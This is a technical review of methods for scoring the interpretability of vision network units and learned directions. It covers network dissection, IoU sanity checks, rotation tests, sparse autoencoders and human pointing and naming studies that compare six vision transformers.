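Allowing up to ten concepts per formula raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. This rise doesn't in itself show that the formulas are easier to understand, because a single concept also counts as a formula, so allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score. The formulas themselves are more informative than the rise. Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The unit's ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes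 football fields. Someone who knew only the label "bullring" would not expect the unit to respond to a tennis court.

Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 units and their formulas. They judged that 88 units (69 percent) had a meaningful theme and that the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. The 88 were of several kinds:

- For 50 units, the concepts in the formula were related, such as different kinds of tower.
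- For 28, the concepts seemed unrelated but the images shared a visual pattern. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the unit detected vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label.
- For 10, the formula narrowed down a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The layer therefore contains some clear units that no single label describes and others that have no one clear meaning. Dissection could still count the second kind as detectors if one of their concepts passed the cut-off. But the researchers made these judgements themselves and did not test whether other people could use the formulas to predict a unit's response.

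The search can also miss the best formula, because it discards most candidates along the way. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduces a search guaranteed to find it. Like dissection's labels, the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) instead find formulas for several ranges of activation.

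### Agreement between annotators across networks

The study behind MILAN comes closer to a comparison of whole networks. To train the system, Hernandez and colleagues collected three human descriptions for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks. Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the 15 images that activated a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and summarized them in one sentence. The researchers measured agreement between annotators with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts. For four of the networks, they also compared dissection's labels with the human descriptions:

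| Network | Training images | Agreement between annotators | Agreement of dissection's labels with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-152 | Places365 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| BigGAN (generates images) | ImageNet | 0.26 | not reported |
| BigGAN (generates images) | Places365 | 0.24 | not reported |
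| DINO, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.23 | not reported |

Dissection finds more detectors in ResNet than in AlexNet, but annotators agreed more about AlexNet's units. This suggests that a higher detector count does not mean clearer units. Dissection's labels also match the human descriptions about equally well in both architectures.

This is only weak evidence that AlexNet is easier to understand. The differences are small, and the units come from different parts of the networks. More than half of the ResNet units are from its last stage, while less than a quarter of the AlexNet units are from its last convolutional layer. Annotators used more adjectives for early layers, and it may be easier to agree on "red objects" than on a complex pattern.

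Different wording can also hide agreement about what a unit detects. For one ResNet unit, the three annotators wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". These phrases have little in common as text, but all three would fit a unit that detects long, thin shapes.

### Sanity checks on IoU

Even with a good list of concepts, dissection needs a measure that distinguishes good labels from bad ones. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested IoU and 17 other measures. They illustrate the problem with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that is active on pets. Recall is the share of the unit's active images that show the concept, and precision is the share of the concept's images that activate the unit.

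| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct label for a unit is "pet", recall gives the same score to "animal", which is too general, and precision gives the same score to "dog" and "cat", which are too specific. Only IoU gives "pet" the single highest score.

The researchers turned this idea into two tests on units from vision and language models. In the missing labels test, they started with a correct concept and deleted half of its labels at random. In the extra labels test, they added wrong labels at random until the concept had twice as many. The score should fall in both cases, and a measure passes a test if its score falls for more than 90 percent of units. IoU fell for 93.6 percent of units with missing labels and 99.8 percent with extra ones. Only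 four other measures clearly passed both tests.

Recall never fell when the researchers added extra labels, and the 2017 rater study in effect measured recall, because raters saw only the images that activated a unit most. A rater would accept "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs, so some of the 71 percent of last-layer labels that raters accepted may be too general. The human descriptions may be too general for the same reason.

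Forced-choice tasks have a similar weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the 2023 experiment as an approximate version of AUC, the probability that an activating image fits the concept better than a non-activating one. AUC passed the missing labels test, but in the extra labels test it decreased for only 59 percent of units. For example, someone who thinks a dog unit detects animals will still choose correctly whenever the other query image shows no animal.

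The researchers also compared the measures on units whose function they already knew, such as output units for particular classes. They scored every pairing of a unit with a possible label and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. They suggest that IoU does worse than correlation because it discards information by reducing each activation to "active" or "inactive".

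Oikarinen and colleagues describe their sanity checks as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure. The checks show that IoU can distinguish better labels from worse ones for the same unit, but not that 0.04 is a sensible cut-off or that the number of unique detectors is a good way to rank networks.

### The philosophical critique and the case for concept lists

Timo Freiesleben raises a more basic objection in his 2023 critique, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. He argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and the network needs the unit for tasks that involve the concept. In his view, an IoU just above 0.04 is poor evidence of the first condition and no evidence of the second. He adds that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any ResNet unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane".

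Units that share a label may detect different varieties of the same thing, so duplicate labels are not necessarily a problem. The 2014 study found six lamp units in the scene network, each responding to a particular type of lamp.

On the second condition, Freiesleben cites the 2018 ablation experiments, in which removing units reduced accuracy for the affected classes by only about 8 percent on average. The 2020 ablation experiments found much larger effects, but the researchers chose the units for their effect on a class, not for their labels, so the result doesn't show that a unit labelled "airplane" helps the network recognize airplanes. Freiesleben notes that another philosopher, Räz, finds the evidence for concepts in single units compelling but also wants researchers to use a variety of methods.

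The second condition is about the network rather than people. A unit could be easy to understand even if it is irrelevant to the network's predictions. The forced-choice task doesn't test a unit's function either.

A concept list's main advantage is that it is explicit. Anyone can look up which concepts and images a score uses, and so can find its mistakes. Gale and colleagues could test the bus units because each had a definite published label from dissection, and Ramaswamy and colleagues could repeat the procedure with other images. Labeling from a list is also repeatable, because the same network and images always produce the same labels, whereas three annotators may describe a unit in three ways.

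Concept lists can also be reused on another network without paying for new human descriptions. The 60,000 human descriptions for MILAN cost 8 cents each, or about $4,800 in total, and describing another network would add to that. Dissection only requires running the existing images through the new network, but someone must first label those images pixel by pixel or train a segmentation model to do it. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates textual explanations of units, also notes that methods of this kind are mainly suited to convolutional units. That makes it harder to extend the 2017 ranking to vision transformers, which the forced-choice experiments already include.

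## Experiments that change the directions being interpreted

Network dissection, the forced-choice task and the MIS all score units one at a time. Researchers can instead score other directions in the same network. If this changes a model's score, the score depends on the choice of directions as well as on the model.

### The rotation test

In 2017, Bau and colleagues changed the directions being interpreted to find out whether single units are worth interpreting. An earlier study had concluded that units in high layers were no more interpretable than random mixtures of units. If so, concepts would turn up in almost any direction, and labeling a unit would reveal little about how the network organizes information. Alternatively, training might line concepts up with individual units, so that most other directions match concepts less well.

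The test used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. The researchers rotated the layer's axes at random, which replaced the units with 256 new directions, still at right angles to one another. Each new direction is a mixture of all the units. If *f*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations on image *x*, *Q* for the rotation and *g* for the rest of the network, the new activations are *r* = *Q f*(*x*), and

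*g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*) = *g*(*f*(*x*))

where *Q*ᵀ is the reverse rotation. A network that undoes the rotation before its later layers therefore makes exactly the same predictions as the original. Yet dissection found 80 percent fewer unique detectors among the new directions than among the units.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether later layers could learn to use the rotated activations without being given the reverse rotation. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places365, then reset and retrained the fully connected layers. Accuracy reached 51.9 percent with the original activations and 51.7 percent with the rotated ones. They then repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. Both networks lost many unique detectors. The Places365 network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

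### Why a rotation removes detectors

An invented layer with two units shows what happens. Unit A is active on dogs and unit B on cars, and the rotation turns both axes by the same angle:

| Direction | Activation on a dog | Activation on a car |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 10 | 0 |
| Unit B | 0 | 10 |
| A turned by 10 degrees | 9.8 | 1.7 |
| B turned by 10 degrees | −1.7 | 9.8 |
| A turned by 45 degrees | 7.1 | 7.1 |
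| B turned by 45 degrees | −7.1 | 7.1 |

After a 45-degree rotation, the first direction, which used to be A, responds equally to dogs and cars, so anyone who looks at it alone sees a mixture. The later layers can still separate the two, because subtracting the second new activation from the first and dividing by √2 gives back 10 for the dog and 0 for the car.

The mixture lowers the IoU. Suppose dogs and cars each cover 1 percent of the pixels and both units are perfect detectors. Unit A's mask covers 0.5 percent of the pixels, all of them dogs, so its IoU with "dog" is 0.5. After the 45-degree turn, half of the mask lies on dogs and half on cars, and the IoU with "dog" falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. This is still well above the cut-off of 0.04, so the direction still counts as a detector after mixing two units. If nine such concepts shared the mask equally, the IoU with each would be just under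 0.04, and the direction would no longer count as a detector for any of them.

A random rotation of 256 units mixes far more than nine units into each new direction. A unit's weight is typically about 1/16 in magnitude, some weights are negative, and no unit dominates by much. But a direction that happens to give one or two units a large weight may still pass the cut-off, which could be why a fifth of the unique detectors remain.

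Bau and colleagues rotated the axes gradually from their original position to the full random rotation, and the number of unique detectors fell as the angle grew. In the example, a 10-degree rotation leaves the response to cars so weak that dogs still produce the strongest activations.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the best unit for each of five concepts with the best rotated direction. For most of the concepts, the unit had both the higher IoU and the more consistent top images. But for heads, the rotated direction's top images also looked highly consistent, and only its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's. A forced-choice task might have given that direction a good score, because it shows people only images at the extremes of activation.

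### Directions that are better than units

The rotation test shows that AlexNet's units match labelled concepts much better than random directions do, but it doesn't show that units are the best choice. A layer with 256 units has infinitely many possible directions, and a random sample is unlikely to include the few that might match a concept better than any unit.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used principal components, which are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, each at right angles to the others. A full set of principal components is also a rotation of the units' axes, but it is fitted to the network's activations on real images.

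Their user study had 22 participants and used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each unit or component, participants saw two rows of images. One row followed the direction from low to high activation, and the other showed the same images in random order. Participants had to pick the row with a coherent transition. On average, they were more accurate for components than for units in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

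Components may have an advantage in this task because the leading ones have more variance than any single unit. The two ends of a row therefore probably look more different, which makes the right order easier to see. Their higher variance also lets a few components summarize a layer. In the first fully connected layer, Dey and colleagues needed 42 components to account for 80 percent of the variance, compared with 2,782 units. The study doesn't contradict the rotation test, since it measures something other than concept matching, and units can be much better than random directions but still worse than well-chosen ones.

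### Units and learned directions in the forced-choice task

Colin and colleagues compared units with learned directions by running the forced-choice task on both. The first version of their study, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), covered only ResNet-50. A March 2026 revision added VGG-16, and the study appeared that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

For ResNet-50 they started from 80 of the units in the 2023 experiment, spread over 43 layers. They learned a separate set of directions for each unit:

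1. Find the 300 images that activate the unit most.
2. Apply non-negative matrix factorization to the whole layer's activations on those images, with ten directions.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.
4. Rank images by their activation along this direction and use the top ones as its reference images.

The factorization can't handle negative numbers, so the researchers replaced each convolutional unit by its counterpart in the normalization layer that follows.

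The revision explains how step 3 chooses a direction, since the choice affects the result. If a unit mixes only three or four patterns, most of the ten directions capture noise, so choosing one at random would put learned directions at a disadvantage. Choosing the direction that matters most to the network's predictions would favour learned directions, because nobody had selected the units that way. Choosing the direction that is most often the strongest seemed fairest.

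Each participant saw only units or only learned directions, and completed 40 trials. The revised study recruited 481 people for its three experiments. The strong reference images came from the top 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

### Solving a trial by category

The first experiment used the task in its usual form, which allows a shortcut. In one trial, the monkeys in the weak reference images make it easy to tell that the unit is not a monkey detector, while the strong reference images show no pattern that is easy to describe. A participant can choose correctly just by rejecting the query image that fits the monkeys.

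For the second experiment, Colin and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut by making both groups of reference images show the same kinds of things. They looked up the ImageNet classes of the strong images, then searched the 400 images with the lowest activations for a set with the same mix of classes. When there was no such set, they searched again using broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. For example, they might match dogs in general instead of one breed.

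The control made the largest difference in the last of ResNet-50's four blocks of layers, where accuracy for units dropped sharply. This makes sense because units near the output tend to respond to whole classes, and the classes at the two extremes are easy to tell apart. Over all layers, however, the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between the experiments with and without the control in either accuracy or the advantage of learned directions.

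The researchers describe the control as only partly successful. Many trials had to rely on the broader categories, and two sets of images can both be "animals" even when one contains fish and the other dogs.

### The scores of the two models

Participants were more accurate with learned directions than with units in both models, but the gain in ResNet-50 was twice as large:

| | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50's lead |
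|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 76.2% | 77.1% | −0.9 points |
| Learned directions | 85.1% | 81.5% | 3.6 points |
| Gain from learned directions | 8.9 points | 4.4 points | |

The two models' units did not differ significantly in interpretability, consistent with the 2023 result that architectures score about the same. ResNet-50 scored higher when the comparison used learned directions instead.

In the 2024 experiments on ResNet-50, the advantage of learned directions grew with depth. Learned directions also mattered more to the network's output than units did. When the researchers set a unit or a learned direction to zero, the score of the image's class fell further for the learned direction in all but one of the blocks. The revision concludes more cautiously that learned directions are at least as relevant to the network's decisions as units are. The test matters because a factorization could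 produce tidy groups of images that have nothing to do with how the network works.

### Axis alignment

To explain why ResNet-50 gained more, Colin and colleagues measured axis alignment, which is how closely a model's learned directions lie to the axes of single units. Alignment is perfect when a direction consists of one unit and poor when its weight is spread over many. Average alignment was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16.

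They infer that ResNet-50 has more superposition. Its features are easier for people to understand than those of VGG-16, but they are spread over more units, so testing single units doesn't reveal the advantage. In their 2026 paper on foundation models, Colin and colleagues treat this as a general problem for rankings based on units.

The inference fits Bau and colleagues' suspicion that batch normalization makes features less aligned with single units, since ResNet-50 uses it and the original VGG-16 does not. But the two networks also differ in depth, width and the use of shortcut connections, and any of these could affect alignment.

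### How well the evidence supports the inference

Two models provide little evidence about what causes a difference. VGG-16 has the higher alignment and the smaller gain, as expected under this explanation, but the difference in alignment is small (0.05), and with two models even an unrelated property would have a 50% chance of fitting the explanation. A convincing test would measure alignment and both kinds of score in a dozen or more networks and check whether the gain from learned directions rises as alignment falls.

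ResNet-50's lead of 3.6 points is also small. In their power analysis, Zimmermann and colleagues had set 10 points as the smallest gap between models that would matter in practice, and Colin and colleagues used that analysis to decide how many people to recruit. By that standard, the two models are still about equally interpretable, whichever directions people see.

The 3.6-point lead could also come partly from the task. When Colin and colleagues later replaced the strong reference images with uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly in 60.0 percent of trials for ResNet-50's units and 53.6 percent for those of a vision transformer. This 6.4-point difference in baseline is larger than the lead, and nobody has measured the baseline for VGG-16. A fixed difference in baseline could change which model ranks first, but it would not explain why ResNet-50 gained more from the change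 of directions, because it would affect both of ResNet-50's scores equally.

Each direction comes from the top images of a single unit, and the researchers did not test the other nine directions for that unit. The scores therefore apply only to the most common pattern within each sampled unit, not to all the features in either network. Splitting 300 images into ten patterns and keeping the most frequent one is also likely to produce a more uniform set of images than the unit had, even if the split is somewhat arbitrary. This may explain part of the gain in both models. It could explain the larger gain in ResNet-50 only if that network's units start out with more mixed images, which is close to what the researchers claim.

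In the 2024 version, Colin and colleagues call the task a "loose proxy" for interpretability, because people can group images correctly without being able to explain what the images share. They prefer to describe the scores as measuring visual coherence.

Learned directions scored 4 to 9 points higher than units in both models and in every experiment. The evidence for the order of the models is weaker, but it is enough to show that models whose units score equally can score differently on other directions.

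### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are now a more common way to learn directions than matrix factorization. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares autoencoder directions with units in every layer of a vision transformer. For each layer, raters saw 640 visualizations, drawn at random from both kinds, without knowing which kind each one was. They judged whether each was interpretable, answering yes (1), maybe (0.5) or no (0). The raters were the researchers themselves and 16 people from outside the field. In every layer, both groups rated the autoencoder's directions significantly higher than the units.

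Interpretability was generally lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Some middle-layer directions responded to things that took effort to recognize, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

This direct human evidence comes from a different architecture and agrees with the results for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. But the raters only judged whether they could see a pattern, and never had to predict a response to a new image. The visualizations also included information about the class that activates a direction most, which could make a direction seem clear because its images belong to one category.

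*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports a much larger gap for CLIP, but with an automated score. The best unit in each layer scored 0.01, while the best direction from an autoencoder with as many directions as the layer has units scored between 0.57 and 0.86. The improvement therefore doesn't come only from having more directions to choose from. About 90 percent of the autoencoder's directions in the last layer scored higher than the original units.

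In a test of the score, 71 people compared pairs of image sets and chose the set in each pair that seemed more focused on a single thing. The majority agreed with the score for 79.0 percent of pairs. Agreement was 55.7 percent when the two sets had almost the same score and 93.5 percent when their scores were far apart. These results support the score as a measure of how similar the top images in a set look, but participants weren't asked to compare CLIP's units with the autoencoder's directions.

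The way the score weights images by activation probably exaggerates the gap. It rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. An autoencoder direction is exactly zero on most images, so those images get no weight. A unit in CLIP usually has some moderate activation on every image, so thousands of unrelated images count towards its score. Even a unit whose top images all showed parrots could score close to zero. Most of these "units" are also coordinates of the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. No activation function acts on these coordinates one by one, so there is less reason to expect features to line up with them than with the neurons that Zimmermann and colleagues tested.

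*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes the wider evidence on autoencoders as inconclusive. The three studies it cites for the advantage of autoencoders over units concern language and protein models, not vision. It also lists five studies that found the learned directions unstable or fragile. Autoencoders are trained to reconstruct accurately with few active directions, and neither property guarantees that a person will understand the result. Ranking models by learned directions avoids the problem of poorly aligned units, but the ranking can change with the method and settings used to learn the directions.

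## Pointing and naming experiments on foundation models

The 2023 forced-choice experiment included two CLIP models but none of the newer foundation models, and its scores may not have been comparable between models. Colin and colleagues addressed both problems in May 2026. They first measured how often people choose correctly when the examples tell them almost nothing about the unit. They then replaced the forced-choice task with one in which people point to a feature and another in which they describe it, and used both to compare six vision transformers.

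### The forced-choice task with uninformative examples

Colin and colleagues measured how much people gain by ruling out the wrong image. For ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 from the 2023 experiment, they replaced the strong reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, at place 25,000 of 50,000. These images carry little information about what the unit detects, so if people could use only the strong examples, they would score about 50 percent without them. Participants instead scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32.

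Colin and colleagues subtract these baselines from the 2023 scores, which reverses the order of the two models. The last row of the table shows a different correction, which does not:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in 2023 | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Score minus baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Usual correction for guessing | 0.575 | 0.569 |

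The usual correction assumes that people recognize the feature in a share *k* of trials and fall back on the baseline *b* in the rest. Their score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, so

*k* = (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

This puts ResNet-50 ahead again, by less than one point. The corrections give different rankings because ResNet-50 can score at most 40 points above its baseline, compared with 46.4 for ViT-B/32. It isn't obvious which correction is better, so the reversal is weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable model.

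The baselines matter more because they differ by 6.4 points, about twice the original gap between the models. Forced-choice scores therefore can't rank models that are this close. The scores are still informative, since ResNet-50 scored 33 points above 50 percent in 2023, and 23 of those points depended on seeing what activates the unit.

### Choosing comparable features

For the new experiments, Colin and colleagues tested learned directions, which they call features, because comparisons of single units can hide differences between models. For each model, they trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on the activations of the final representation, using all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *K* most active features for each image patch and sets the rest to zero. Each autoencoder has ten times as many features as the representation has units, which gives 3,840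 features for the small transformer ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the other five models.

The earlier experiments sampled units at random, so one model's sample might contain more simple patterns than another's. Here, the same images determined the choice of features in every model:

1. Take one image from each of 559 broad categories of ImageNet classes.
2. Train a linear classifier to recognize the ImageNet classes from the model's final representation, without changing the model.
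3. For each image, calculate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's prediction, by multiplying the feature's activation by the rate at which the prediction changes with it.
4. Keep the three features that contribute most.

This gives 1,677 trials per model. For a photograph of a mud turtle, the experiment compares the features that matter most to each model in recognizing mud turtles. The researchers left out features that are active on most images. Since one feature can be important for several images, the number of different features ranges from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for the supervised ViT-B.

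Most features got only one or a few pointing trials. A pilot with 80 DINOv2 units had suggested that testing many features briefly is better than testing a few thoroughly. Random subsets of 30 units, with all their data, gave a more stable average (standard deviation 0.014) than all 80 units with one image and three trials each (0.028). The pilot's figure for 60 units, 0.006, is too low, because 60 units drawn from the same 80 must have nearly the same average as all 80. But testing many features briefly still seems better, since features differ so much from one another.

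### Pointing to a feature

Localizability measures whether a person can predict where a feature is active in a new image. Participants see a feature visualization, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. They then click where they expect the feature to be in a single new image, so they cannot answer by ruling out a second one.

The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image many times and records the feature's activation each time. Pixels get a high value if the activation tends to be high when they are visible. A heatmap of the new image, slightly blurred, determines the score of the click. Let *p* be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and *p*_μ the share whose value is no higher than the image's mean. The score is

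*s* = 0.5 · *p* / *p*_μ if *p* < *p*_μ

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 · (*p* − *p*_μ) / (1 − *p*_μ) otherwise

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. A focal feature, with activation concentrated in a small part of the image, might have 90 percent of its pixels below the mean, in which case a click at the 95th percentile scores 0.75. If a more diffuse feature has half of its pixels below the mean, a click there scores 0.95.

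Random clicks score 0.75 − 0.5*p*_μ on average, which is 0.50 for the diffuse feature and 0.30 for the focal one. Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance level, but this is true only if the mean activation is also the median. Scores therefore have a fixed meaning relative to the average activation, but the score expected from guessing varies between features, and probably between models.

### Describing a feature

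Semanticity measures whether a person can say what a feature represents. Participants see the same explanation, write a short description and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers chose about 300 features per model for this task, spread evenly from the lowest to the highest localizability scores, and collected several descriptions of each.

CLIP, which can represent both images and text as vectors, scores the descriptions. For each of the nine photographs, the researchers cropped a 96-by-96-pixel square around the peak of the heatmap, about a fifth of the image. The score is the average cosine similarity between the description and the nine crops. The crops are meant to reward people who do more than name the main object. For one feature, "stingray" scores 0.261 with crops and "stingray's bulging eyes" scores 0.29, while both score 0.312 with whole images.

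These scores range only from about 0.13 to 0.35. A description paired with images of a different feature scores 0.19 on average, which is the chance level. The measure was called nameability in the first version of the paper, but the revised version calls it plausibility and reports a separate score for agreement.

### The ranking of six transformers

Two of the models, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned from class labels. The other four are foundation models of the same size as ViT-B. In the first version of the study, about 440 people took part through the recruitment website Prolific. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. The table gives each model's median localizability and semanticity, and its average confidence:

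| Model | Training | Localizability | Semanticity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | self-supervised | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | self-supervised | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that every foundation model they tested is less interpretable than the supervised models. The conclusion is well supported for ViT-B, which beats all four foundation models by a significant margin. It is much less certain for ViT-S, which leads DINOv3 and CLIP by less than one point in the pointing task. ViT-S is also smaller than the other models, so the comparison between models of equal size includes only one supervised model, ViT-B.

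In the naming task, both supervised models score higher than all four foundation models. The gaps are not trivial relative to chance, though they look small on this scale. SigLIP scores 0.063 above chance, three quarters of ViT-S's 0.084.

Using CLIP to score descriptions of its own features could favor it, so the researchers rescored 4,470 descriptions with six other networks that compare images and text. Among the five models of equal size, the supervised one always came first and SigLIP always last, even when SigLIP did the scoring. The order of the other three was less stable. For example, CLIP fell below both DINO models when BLIP did the scoring.

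A more serious concern is that everything in the comparison comes from ImageNet, including the images that determine which features people see. Supervised training on image classes may shape a model's features around such categories. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It tests how well single coordinates of a model's representation detect 12 broad ImageNet categories, such as birds and vehicles. The best coordinate of a supervised ViT-Base outperformed DINOv2's best for nine of the 12. For dogs, the scores were 0.758 and 0.666, where 0.5 is chance.

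If foundation models have clear features for things that ImageNet classes don't require, this selection would rarely include them. The ranking therefore compares the features that models use to classify ImageNet photographs. Repeating the study with scenes, medical images or text in photographs could show whether the supervised models keep their lead.

### Confidence and accuracy

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which ranked last in localizability and second to last in semanticity. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is, and note that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable features.

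Across the six models, the rank correlation between confidence and localizability is only 0.09, but it rises to 0.90 without DINOv2. The other five models' confidence ratings are so close together (3.38 to 3.61) that their order may not be reliable. The low correlation is best read as a warning about DINOv2, a popular model.

The new result also doesn't contradict the 2023 experiment, in which confident answers about photographs were more often correct for almost every model. The 2023 result compares answers about the same model, while the new one compares the averages of different models. People may know which DINOv2 features they understand best and still overestimate how well they understand DINOv2 in general.

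### Correlations with other properties of the models

To find out why some models score higher, Colin and colleagues compared the scores with several other measures. Three measure how well a model performs a task: classifying ImageNet images, labelling the regions of a scene, and grouping the parts of an image that belong to the same object. Another measures how much the image regions that matter to a model overlap with those that people attend to.

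The researchers also measured whether a model judges similarity as people do. In these tests, people pick the odd one out of three images, and the model should pick the same one. The judgments can be coarse, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, or fine, involving differences within a category, such as between species of butterfly.

Finally, they measured locality, or how focal a model's features are, by applying the Hoyer measure to the heatmaps of each feature's top nine images. For a heatmap *x* with *n* pixels,

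*H* = (√*n* − ‖*x*‖₁ / ‖*x*‖₂) / (√*n* − 1)

where ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖*x*‖₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. *H* is 0 if all pixels are equally active and 1 if only one is active. With 100 pixels, it is 0.56 if 25 are equally active and 0.89 if only four are.

| Property | Correlation with localizability | Correlation with semanticity |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 |
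| Labelling scene regions | −0.54 | −0.77 |
| Grouping parts of objects | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Overlap with regions people attend to | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Fine similarity, NIGHTS dataset | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Fine similarity, Levels dataset | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Coarse similarity, THINGS dataset | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity, Levels dataset | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Only the correlations for locality and coarse similarity on THINGS are statistically significant. Colin and colleagues take the results to mean that a model's interpretability is independent of its ability and depends on focal features and a human-like organization of broad categories.

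### How much six models can show

With six models, a correlation has to be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the study can't distinguish a fairly strong relationship from none. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and localizability is −0.48, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.54. This is close to the −0.54 that the automated survey of 835 models found between accuracy and the MIS. The correlation between semanticity and labelling scene regions, −0.77, falls just short of significance. A trade-off between ability and interpretability therefore remains possible, even though the paper's abstract rules one out.

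The positive findings are also uncertain. The first version reports 22 correlations with the two scores, including those for some additional measures in the appendix. Four of them are significant, and chance alone would produce about one. If the threshold is made stricter to allow for 22 tests, only the correlation between locality and semanticity remains significant.

The paper's coefficients appear to be ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which depend on the scores themselves, although the paper labels them Spearman's rank correlations. With six models and no ties, a rank correlation can only take certain values, such as 0.83, 0.89, 0.94 and 1, so the reported 0.84, 0.91 and 0.99 can't be rank correlations. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference paper from the same group (Colin, Oliver and Serre), gives the per-model figures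 for coarse similarity on THINGS. Their ordinary correlation with localizability is 0.84, as reported, but their rank correlation is only 0.77, below the 0.89 required for significance with six models.

Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six models is a small sample, and that properties such as locality and coarse similarity may vary together. If the models with focal features also organize categories as people do, these data can't show which of the two properties helps people.

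### Whether the scoring favours focal features

Locality and localizability both come from RISE heatmaps, so part of their correlation could be an artefact. Someone who understands that a focal feature detects the eyes of fish can click right on the peak of its heatmap. A feature for underwater scenes may be just as easy to understand, but its heatmap could be high almost everywhere. The rank of the clicked pixel would then depend mostly on small random variations, and even someone who understood the feature perfectly would score around 0.5. Lucky clicks would not explain the correlation, because random clicks score lower on focal features.

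Another possible shortcut is to click on the main object without thinking about the feature. This would work best for models whose features lie on objects, which may be more common after training on object labels. To rule it out, researchers would need to measure how well people do when they click without having seen any examples. Colin and colleagues measured the same kind of baseline for the forced-choice task.

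In the naming results, locality has an even higher correlation with semanticity, which suggests that it is more than an artefact of clicking. The crops around the heatmap's peak could also favour focal features, but the supervised models still led when the researchers scored descriptions against whole images. They scored 0.276 and 0.277, while the foundation models reached at most 0.260.

The researchers also scored the same clicks again with heatmaps from another method, HSIC, which measures how strongly a feature's activation depends on each region of the image:

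| Model | RISE | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

When the heatmap is changed, all the scores fall by between 6 and 14 points. ViT-B still comes first, and SigLIP and DINOv2 are still the bottom two. But DINOv3 and CLIP now beat ViT-S, so it is no longer true that every foundation model scores below both supervised models. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.71, which is not significant with six models. Colin and colleagues conclude that the main pattern is not specific to RISE, which is fair for the top and bottom of the ranking but not for the middle.

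### Locality in the 2023 and 2026 studies

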